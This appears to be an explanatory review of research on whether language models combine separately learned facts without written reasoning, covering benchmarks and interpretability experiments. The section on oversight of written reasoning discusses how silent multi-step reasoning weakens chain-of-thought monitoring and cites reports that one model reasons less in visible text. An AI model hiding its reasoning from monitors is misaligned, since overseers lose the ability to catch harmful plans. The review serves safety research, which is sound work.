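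$$0.99 \times 0.65 \approx 0.64, \qquad \frac{0.20}{0.64} \approx 0.31$$

The model therefore combined the facts in about three of every ten cases in which it knew both, a compositionality gap of roughly 70 percent. This is an estimate, because it was calculated by multiplying averages across question types with widely varying accuracy. It also includes any answers the model guessed correctly.

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its subtitle stated that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. Balesni and colleagues had expected to find a limitation like the reversal curse. The experiment with Nadia adapts a method that other researchers published in December 2024, and its result shows that the subtitle's claim does not hold in general. In the retitled paper, Balesni and colleagues warn that questions about the real world can make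 models look more capable than they are because of memorised pairs, while invented facts can make them look less capable because fine-tuning may not store facts as ordinary training does.

### Natural facts in newer models

If invented facts understate what models can do, a fair test needs facts that models learned in ordinary training, combined in ways that are unlikely to appear in the training data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built such a test and published results in January 2026. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The first hop is from Tesla to 86, and the second is from 86 to radon. Other questions go from a number to the winner of an award in a given year, or to the US state with that number in the order of admission.

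Greenblatt controlled for shortcuts through question design, without searching any training data. The facts in each question are unrelated, so few documents are likely to mention, for example, Tesla's death and radon together. Each question template has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. The same holds for the intermediate values. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that practically name the bridge entity. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

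Missing knowledge explains little of the failure on these questions, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. The model answered 99.7 percent of the single-hop questions correctly and 96.8 percent of the multi-hop questions when it could write out its reasoning.

The strongest models did far better than older ones when answering without written reasoning. Many of them also improved when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the model computes hidden states for each of them, which lets it do more processing before it answers.

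| Model | Counting added | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. Opus 4's three-hop results are also close to what guessing could achieve, so only Gemini's are clear evidence of three-hop reasoning. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

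This drop seems to reflect some limit on the length of the chain, beyond independent errors in joining facts. A two-hop question requires the model to join facts once, and a three-hop question twice. If each join succeeded independently 60 percent of the time, Gemini would get 36 percent of three-hop questions right, close to the 34 percent that Greenblatt measured. The same calculation gives 22 percent for four hops, but Gemini scored at or barely above chance. However, the longer questions also use a different mix of facts, which could explain part of the difference.

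Google offers no way to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's answer for it, allowed at most 20 tokens and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a bit under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated Gemini's results. The scores also depend on which facts are tested. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52 percent instead of 31, while Gemini scored 53 instead of 60.

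Even so, models have become better at using numbers as bridges. In 2024, the best models could hardly ever use a year as a bridge in SOCRATES. The bridges in Greenblatt's questions are mostly numbers, such as ages, atomic numbers and years, and Gemini 3 Pro got more than half of the two-hop questions right. The two test sets are too different to compare exactly, but a general inability to use numbers as bridges would have shown up in both.

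Greenblatt's results also contradicted a prediction by the researcher Leo Gao, who suggested in January 2023 that future models would still struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. Gao proposed two test questions. One asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The other asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini was correct 80 percent of the time with counting added and 20 percent without it, while Opus 4.5 always failed. Adding two facts is easier than chaining them because the model can look up both at once. The second question also requires the model to use the sum for another lookup.

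### GPT-6 Astra and longer chains

A smaller test from September 2026 suggests that the limit has moved again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, running each at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

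In the most informative series, the question stays the same but starts at different points in the chain. The full version starts with Einstein's birth city, then goes to the longest river flowing through it and the capital farthest downstream on that river. It then goes to the inventor the capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number.

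| Starting point | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Every row concerns the same chain, so the table can't give a general success rate for chains of each length. The final step also makes guessing easier than in Greenblatt's questions, because surnames rarely have more than a dozen letters and few elements have such low atomic numbers. Guessing could explain part of Sol's 30 percent in the first row, but it can't easily explain Astra's 62 and 70 percent. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, some involving fairly rare facts, and Sol two or three. The two sets of questions differ too much to rank Astra against Gemini 3 Pro.

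Astra may also differ from earlier models in its design. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that it uses "recurrent depth", passing hidden states through some of the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. If so, Astra's results show what a looped transformer can do, and an ordinary transformer of the same size might not match them.

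### Oversight of written reasoning

Reading an AI system's chain of thought can reveal that it is planning something harmful, most reliably when the system can't plan without writing. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation, so it has to write down intermediate results to solve a complex problem. If models couldn't combine even two facts silently, a plan with many steps would probably have to appear in the text, which is why Balesni and colleagues studied the question. Results such as Gemini's and Astra's give less reason to expect this. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, safety researchers say that Astra reasons less in visible text, though Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has committed to keeping its chain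 of thought interpretable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a design allows without writing, to help companies disclose it. Trivia questions measure the danger only indirectly, because the facts that a harmful plan needs may already be in the prompt or closely associated in the model's memory. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches agents attempting harmful tasks.

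### Which form of the curse survives

Transformers can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step, so the two-hop curse is false as a general claim. The 20 percent accuracy in the experiment with Nadia is enough to show this, and newer models do much better on natural facts. The narrower claim that has held up is that a model can know two facts perfectly and still be unable to combine them if it learned both only as isolated statements about unfamiliar entities.

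Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found this narrower failure in models that had not learned the facts only through fine-tuning, which answers one objection to the experiment with Russ and Hay. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could answer 97 percent of single-hop questions, such as who someone's friend is or when that friend was born, but only about 1 percent of questions that asked for the friend's birthday in one step. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

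The researchers then added composed statements about one group of people to the training text. These gave facts about a person's friend, and some of them named the friend. Adding only the statements that named the friend did not help. The model did best with both kinds, correctly answering 76 percent of two-hop questions about people in this group who were left out of the later question-and-answer training. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, it still answered about 1 percent correctly, although it got 82 percent of the single-hop questions about them right. The gain may not reflect composition, since the model could have stored the composed statements as additional facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method.

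They also suggest that a model must have seen people in composed contexts before it can combine facts about them. That is too strong as a general rule, because Llama had never seen Nadia in such a context and could still sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. But Llama had probably seen Scala in many contexts during its original training. In the biographies, both the person in the question and the friend who served as the bridge were missing from composed statements, so the experiment can't show which absence mattered. Together, the two results suggest that the bridge entity matters. A model may be able to combine facts about a new person and a familiar bridge, but not facts linked by a bridge it has seen only in isolated facts.

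No one has tested this narrower curse on the strongest current models. GPT-4o is the most capable model Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on fully invented facts, and Greenblatt and Subramani used only facts that models already knew. Correct answers to questions about radon or the Danube therefore don't show that a 2026 model could learn about Russ and Hay from separate documents and then name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

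## What happens inside the model between the first fact and the second

When a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it may have identified John Lennon first or gone directly from the song to the answer. Early research mostly supported a sequential account, in which lower layers find the bridge entity (here, Lennon) and higher layers use it to find the answer. A model can then fail because it finds the first fact too late to look up the second. Later experiments with longer questions cast doubt on this strict order.

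### Testing each hop separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested three LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which they call the recall score. Then they replaced the song with "Thriller", or "the singer" with "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer referred to Wonder. If the model performs the first hop, the original phrase should give the higher score more often than the 50% expected by chance.

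To test the second hop, they shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increases the recall score, then checked whether the model's next-word predictions became more similar to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Because the test compares two sets of predictions, it works even if the model doesn't know who Wonder's mother is.

| Share of prompts with the expected result | 7B | 13B | 70B |
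|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Each figure comes from the layer with the best result, which makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. The first hop improved with model size but the second did not, which might explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger versions of GPT-3.

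In the 7B model, both tests succeeded at the same layer for up to 46 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance. But two independent tests with success rates of 71 and 64 percent would both succeed about 45 percent of the time, so the combined figure adds little to the two separate rates. Results also varied widely by question type. In the 70B model, both tests succeeded for more than 64 percent of prompts in 12 of the 52 types, such as questions about the national anthem of the country led by a named president.

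### Following "Imagine" through the layers

To locate each hop, Biran and colleagues applied Patchscopes at "Imagine", the first point at which the model has read the song and both relations, and at "is", the last token. When the six models answered correctly, the researchers found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46 to 75 percent of cases and the final answer at "is" in 71 to 86 percent.

The table shows the sequence in LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers. It uses *Imagine* as an example, but each layer number is the average layer at which that step first became detectable across all the questions the model answered correctly.

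| Step | Position | Layer | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State encodes Lennon | "Imagine" | 9 | Lennon appears too late or not at all |
| Information moves to the last token | "Imagine" to "is" | 10 | It moves before the state encodes Lennon |
| State encodes Ono | "is" | 14 | These layers lack the fact about Lennon's spouse |
| Layers promote Ono's name in the output | "is" | 27–28 | Lennon's name outweighs hers |

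To detect the second step, the researchers blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity in the last token's hidden state and in what each layer added to it. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78 to 97 percent of correct answers. For the final step, they applied the output map separately to what the attention and feed-forward layers contributed. In all six models, feed-forward layers promoted the correct answer more often than attention did.

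If the last token receives Lennon and then looks up his wife, Lennon should become readable there before Ono, but in three of the six models, including LLaMA 3 8B, the answer became readable there slightly earlier on average than the bridge entity. This may mean little, because the two averages cover different questions and Patchscopes may miss a bridge entity that is present. The evidence for a sequence therefore comes mainly from comparing "Imagine" with the last token, and less from the order of events at the last token.

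### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

If later layers lack the second fact, giving the bridge entity to earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded the hidden state at one position in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted that state at the same position in an earlier layer. The model then processed the state through all the following layers, including some it had already used to produce that state. The method adds no outside information.

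Depending on the model, back-patching at "Imagine" produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of composition errors, and back-patching at the last token did so in 36 to 62 percent. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at the last token tended to move a state from an upper layer to a much lower one, as one would expect if the lower layers hold facts that the upper ones lack.

These rates count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. They show what an ideal choice of layers could achieve, but there is not yet a way to make that choice without knowing the answer. A successful correction also doesn't explain why the model originally failed. It may have needed facts stored in lower layers, or just more steps of computation.

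### When the bridge entity outweighs the answer

Word order changes what the model can work out at each position. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. The state at "mother" can encode the bridge entity, Maria, but it can't reflect the request for her spouse, because the word "spouse" comes later.

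Llama 2 7B answers even a one-hop question in stages, according to an analysis that traced how individual neurons contributed to the scores of possible answers. The model's state at "Mozart's" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so it has to serve both questions. Layers 7 to 20 add general information about Mozart, including both parents' names. At the relation word and the last token, layers 20 to 31 combine this information with the relation to select one name.

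In failed two-hop questions, the last token takes information about Maria from "mother" at around layer 28. The few remaining layers raise Leopold's score, but they raise Maria's more. This only partly fits the simplest version of the sequential account, because the late layers do hold some of the second fact, but their contribution is too weak to outweigh the name the model has already found.

Yu and colleagues compared three candidates in 568 questions where all the entities were people: the correct answer, the bridge entity, and the answer from skipping the first hop (Constanze, Mozart's own wife). The correct answer ranked highest in 52.3 percent of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4 percent, far more often than the third candidate, at 5.3 percent. The comparison ignores all other possible answers, so 52.3 percent is not the model's accuracy.

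They then designed a component called back attention, which learns the kind of transfer that back-patching does by hand. The model first processes the prompt as usual. An early layer then forms queries from its own states $h_s$ and attends to states $h_t$ that later layers computed during that first pass:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_s W^q)(h_t W^k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_t W^v W^o$$

The matrices $W$ are trained and $d$ is the length of the query vectors. The model adds $B$ to the early layer's input and recomputes everything above it. On sums of two or three numbers below 100, a one-layer transformer scored 83.8 percent, a two-layer transformer scored 92.5 percent, and a one-layer transformer with back attention scored 93.8 percent.

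Yu and colleagues also trained back attention in the sixth layer of four existing models. On Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions, Llama 3 8B improved from 11.5 to 47.8 percent, and the other three gained 30 to 34 points. In the Mozart example, back attention moved states from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, as the explanation of the failures predicts. These gains are relative to the original models, which had no extra training on these tasks, so the training itself may account for part of the improvement.

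### Texas between Dallas and Austin

The experiments so far show where a bridge entity is readable and that extra processing helps. A more direct test replaces the bridge entity with another and checks whether the answer changes to match. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

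"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable substitute, trained to have 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. This makes it possible to graph which features activate which others on a given prompt. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin" together with the features for "capital". A shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas step also contributes to the answer in the same run.

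Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested its predictions in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut from Dallas had controlled the output, the model should still have answered "Austin".

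This swap is stronger evidence for a real intermediate step than a Patchscopes description, because the answer changed to match the swapped-in bridge entity. It doesn't show how much each route contributes without an intervention. It is also one of the method's successes, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

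Most of this research used two-hop questions. Four-hop questions test the sequential account more strictly, since each entity should appear only after the one it depends on. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was born should find Lennon, then Ono, then Japan, and finally Tokyo.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this prediction on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B using MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions. They kept only the questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each single-hop part. Using the same Patchscopes setup as Biran and colleagues, they recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable, both at the last token of the subject (here "Imagine") and at the last token of the question.

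| Average earliest layer | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity at the subject | 4.61 | 4.08 | 5.61 |
| Llama 3 8B: answer at the last token | 10.11 | 4.64 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J: first bridge entity at the subject | 4.35 | 3.60 | 5.37 |
| GPT-J: answer at the last token | 8.38 | 5.05 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions in Llama, the answer became readable more than a layer before the first bridge entity. In the example, the state at the end of the question would yield "Tokyo" before the state at "Imagine" yielded "John Lennon". Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They observed none on two-hop questions, which could explain why earlier research missed it. However, the averages for GPT-J show no inversion for any number of hops.

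The way attention works makes the Llama result more significant. The last token's state after layer 4 can draw only on what earlier tokens held after layer 3. If that state really contains "Tokyo" and the state at "Imagine" does not yet contain Lennon, the model can't have derived Tokyo from Lennon.

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues extend Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall, in which early layers collect facts about the subject and later attention extracts one. In their version, probabilistic recall-and-extract, the early layers adjust the likelihood of many possible entities without working through the hops in order. Recall happens "vertically", as one token passes through successive layers, and "horizontally", as later tokens gain more context. Words such as "capital" and "country" at the end of the question might therefore bring up Tokyo before the model has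 identified Lennon. Deeper attention layers then select the answer from what the model has recalled.

The proposal treats the final probability as a sum over different routes $\pi$ through the model:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(\text{answer} \mid \pi, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question. One route goes through every bridge entity, and another recalls the answer directly. The sequential account is the special case in which the first route has nearly all the weight. Back-patching also fits the proposal, because inserting a hidden state from a deep layer into an early one could strengthen recall of the answer there. It is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

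### What an early readout proves

The case for inversion depends on the first layer at which Patchscopes output mentions an entity, so a single chance mention is enough to make the entity look readable at that layer. Liu and colleagues note that states from early layers can produce random text, which often contains common names such as countries and cities.

Biran and colleagues' setup produces three texts for each layer into which the researchers insert a state, or 96 texts per source layer in a 32-layer model. Suppose each text has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the right entity by accident. If the texts were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be

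$$1 - 0.999^{96} \approx 9\%$$

for one source layer and 38 percent for the first five. The real texts are not independent, so these numbers only show how quickly small errors accumulate. An answer such as "Tokyo" is also easier to hit by accident than a performer's name. If longer questions end more often in common place names, noise alone could make inversion seem to grow with the number of hops.

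Liu and colleagues tried to remove noise by keeping only the 10 percent of texts most similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they applied this filter to all texts together, and to 0.78 when they applied it to each question separately. The direction of the effect stayed the same under the filter, but its size depended heavily on how they applied it.

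They also counted the questions in Llama for which both the first bridge entity and the answer were readable. The answer appeared first in 70 percent of four-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 37 percent of two-hop questions. So two-hop questions show no inversion on average, but many of them do individually. A few extreme cases therefore don't explain the effect, though false detections could also affect these counts.

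Patchscopes can also miss an entity that the state contains. Biran and colleagues failed to find the bridge entity at its expected position in a quarter to a half of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. So the state may have contained Lennon before the first description that mentions him. A mention may also reflect a related concept, because "Paris" and "cities" probably overlap in a model's hidden states, according to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Li and colleagues found that these descriptions can also contain the describing model's own knowledge.

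Liu and colleagues also tested which states affect the answer. They added random noise to the subject's initial vector, recorded the resulting states, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. They measured each original state's contribution by how much the correct answer's probability dropped. In GPT-J, early states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, especially for questions with more hops, but in Llama they mattered much less than those at the subject.

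This result complicates their interpretation. The inversion appears on average in Llama, yet Llama's early states at the end of the question have little influence on the answer. In GPT-J those states have more influence, but the answer doesn't appear early on average. An early answer may sometimes act as a hint, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but the order of the readouts doesn't show when it does.

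### Several routes through the same model

Whether the two accounts conflict depends on how broadly one applies them. It is too strict to say that every multi-hop answer passes through each bridge entity in order, since even Haiku's answer about Dallas also used a shortcut. The weaker claim that models sometimes find a bridge entity and use it is compatible with recall-and-extract, and the swap of Texas for California supports it.

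Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence of both routes in Llama 3 3B (*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025). When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the logit lens nearly always showed the English opposite partway through. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the model answered correctly. In 82 percent of the examples they analysed, the signal for the intermediate step was either strong or very weak.

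They also found a pattern in which tasks take the direct route. For some tasks, the vector for the answer in the output map is roughly the vector for the input plus a constant:

$$u(\text{answer}) \approx e(\text{input}) + t$$

where $t$ is the same for every example of the task. The better this approximation fitted, the weaker the signal for the intermediate step. Across tasks, the fit accounted for 65 percent of the variation in that signal. Such a task may work more like a single learned relation than like two hops. The logit lens can miss information, so the lack of a visible director is weaker evidence than the presence of a visible opposite.

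Pan and colleagues describe a similar division in work that used Patchscopes. The model built a representation of the bridge entity when it reasoned through both hops, but not when it relied on a shortcut. Differences between questions could therefore account for much of the disagreement. A set of long questions may contain more questions whose answers are easy to guess from the wording, and an average over the set would mix direct and sequential answers.

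Another test asks whether questions with more hops use more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on later computation. They summarised the results as a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$. The score rises when later layers matter more. On MQuAKE it did not rise with the number of hops, which counts against a strict sequence of one hop after another. The test used only 20 questions for each number of hops and averaged over several positions in the answer, so it could miss a sequence that occurs in some questions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) used short stories about family relations with one-word answers, which give more control over difficulty, and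 obtained results that partly diverge from this finding.

Models trained specifically for multi-hop reasoning can learn to look up one fact after another. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in the first layer, while changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers. General-purpose models are less likely to rely on sequential lookups when a direct association often gives the right answer.

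### Two hops within the prompt

When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't depend on which layers store them, but it still has to find the bridge entity and then the right fact about it. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models statements with invented names, such as "A is a species in the genus B" and "The genus B belongs to the family C", and asked for the family of A.

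Llama 2 7B could do this when the prompt contained only one such chain. Adding a second, unrelated chain halved the probability of the correct answer. With up to five chains, the model gave about the same probability to the correct family as to each of the others, so it was guessing among them. Its wrong answers named a family that belonged to another species in the prompt, which makes them both composition errors and misbindings.

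To study how a model learns to do better than guessing, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. Each prompt listed five chains of arbitrary symbols, then repeated the first symbol of one chain, and the model had to predict how that chain ended. For about 400 training steps, the model slowly learned to guess among the five possible endings. After about 800 steps, its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

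Suppose the model sees two chains, A→B→C and D→E→F, and is asked about A. In both stages of training, the first layer copies each symbol into the state of the one it points to, so B's state also contains A, and C's also contains B. The early model then adds evidence for every symbol that another points to (B, C, E and F) and subtracts evidence for every symbol that points to another (A, B, D and E). B and E cancel out, which leaves C and F, so the model can recognise the end of a chain but not which chain it belongs to.

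After the sudden improvement, the second layer uses A to find B's state, which contains A, and copies B to the last token. The third layer uses B to find C in the same way. Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. It takes one layer to copy the symbols and one more for each hop, so $k$ hops need $k + 1$ layers.

To explain why the improvement is sudden, they reduced the mechanism to three adjustable strengths, one for each layer:

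$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N)$$

$$S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

The values $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ measure how well each step works, and $N$ is 23, the length of the prompt. Each step depends on the ones before it. When all three strengths start at zero, $w_1$ is about 0.04 and $w_2$ about 0.02, so raising $\gamma$ by 10 would add less than 0.01 to the attention score in the third layer. The final step can't improve much until the first two work, and once they do, all three reinforce one another. In simulations, this reduced model made no progress for about 1,000 training steps and then improved abruptly. It did not first learn to guess, because it omits the guessing mechanism.

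Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each. The model learned to answer correctly with high probability, and still did so when prompts contained four distracting chains. The sequential query mechanism predicts this result, because a lookup by name works however many other chains there are. But the evidence that Llama uses this mechanism comes from its answers, and another way of matching names could generalise equally well.

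## Why facts learned separately do not combine

Llama 3 8B could give Russ's spouse as Hay and Hay's birthplace as Showing, but without chain of thought it could not give the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Researchers have tested explanations based on where the model stores the second fact, how it represents the bridge entity (here, Hay), and how each fact was used in the training data.

### Facts in the wrong order of layers

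In a single pass, a model can retrieve Hay as Russ's spouse and then use Hay to retrieve Showing, Hay's birthplace, only if it stores the birthplace in a later layer than the marriage.

Balesni and colleagues calculated that if each fact sits in a random layer, the two are in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50 percent. This is a lower bound because a model may store a fact more than once. With two copies of each fact at random depths, the order fails only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which happens one time in six. Layer order alone therefore does not explain the models' chance-level accuracy.

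In Experiment 2 of their paper, the researchers tested this directly by forcing Llama 3 8B to learn the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then all layers on two-hop questions, and repeated the cycle once. The loss on new two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

This result rules out less than it seems to, because the experiment controlled where the second fact was stored but not what kind of input could retrieve it. Layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contain the word "Hay". The two-hop question doesn't contain that word, so whatever the lower layers produce for "Russ's spouse" has to retrieve the birthplace instead.

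In the other half of Experiment 2, the researchers tried to make the model represent the bridge entity as it read the question. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss and $c$ sets the weight of the extra term. This term applied to the hidden state after layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. One version rewarded states that the logit lens decodes as "Hay". The other rewarded similarity to the embedding of "Hay", the vector the model starts with when that word is in the input.

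The extra loss reached zero on the training questions. On new questions, the similarity to the right embedding was only about 0.2 (1 would be perfect), which is close to chance. The model had apparently memorised a bridge entity for each training question without learning to find new ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model could have used Hay if it had found it.

### A second copy of each fact

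Small transformers trained from scratch allow a cleaner test because experimenters control all the training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, and on two-hop questions built from 95 percent of these facts (the combined facts). The other 5 percent (the isolated facts) appeared only on their own.

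After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but had never correctly answered more than 9.2 percent of new two-hop questions about combined facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. But its accuracy on two-hop questions about isolated facts was still zero after two million steps.

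Patching and the logit lens showed that, by layer 5 of the trained model, the hidden state at the first relation encodes the bridge entity, and that the layers above use it to find the answer. The model can't go back to its lower layers, so the upper layers must store their own copy of every fact used as a second step.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the model has to store. With $N$ facts and $\phi$ two-hop training questions per fact, the two solutions need about

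$$N_{\text{memorise}} = (1 + \phi)N, \qquad N_{\text{combine}} \le 2N$$

entries. At $\phi = 7.2$, memorising every answer takes more than four times as much storage as keeping two copies of each fact. The model memorises first because that is quicker to learn. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then gradually favours the more economical solution. As this account predicts, stronger weight decay and a higher $\phi$ both sped up grokking, while more data at the same $\phi$ did not.

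The account also explains why the model fails with isolated facts. They are never the second step in a training example, so training does not reward the model for copying them into the upper layers. A task that required comparing two entities' ages supports this explanation. The model looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, so it needed no second copy, and it succeeded even with isolated facts.

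Long training may not be essential to the mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that reuse their layers follow the same route on familiar kinds of question before and after grokking.

### A bridge entity that works only as an output

Balesni and colleagues suggest a different bottleneck. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains the model to produce Hay as an output, using an internal state that raises the score of the word "Hay". Learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond to Hay as an input. These two internal representations of Hay may have little in common, so the result of the first lookup may fail to trigger the second. Chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as input.

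In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this bottleneck in an eight-layer transformer trained on data with the same design as Wang and colleagues'. They divided the test questions into four sets by whether each fact was combined or isolated.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | About 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Over 80% |
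| Combined | Isolated | Near 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% |

Whether the model fails depends only on how it learned the second fact. In the *Imagine* example, the model can combine the two facts if it has seen the song's performer only as a separate fact, but not if it has seen Lennon's marriage only that way.

To check the first hop, Zhang and colleagues swapped bridge states at layer 5. For the question about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, they would replace the state encoding Lennon with one recorded after another fact that leads to Lennon, such as the performer of "Jealous Guy". If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", the two states are interchangeable. Early in training, such swaps usually failed. Swaps using states from combined facts began to work as accuracy rose in the first row of the table, and those using states from isolated facts began to work later, as accuracy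 rose in the second row. The model therefore ends up with a usable bridge entity even when the first fact is isolated.

Learning single facts does not train the upper layers to retrieve them. When the model learns "Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono", its lower layers have already retrieved Ono by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that state into the word "Ono". They therefore don't learn to get from Lennon to Ono, which a two-hop question requires them to do.

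Two tests support this explanation. In the first, a linear map predicted the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. This suggests that for single facts, the upper layers do little more than re-express what layer 5 has already computed. In the second, blocking attention to the preceding token in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected answers about single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

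They then trained layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, using hidden states for the entity and relation instead of words. This extra training included no two-hop questions about isolated facts, yet accuracy in the last two rows rose substantially. This result is the strongest evidence for their account because supplying the missing ability reduced the failure.

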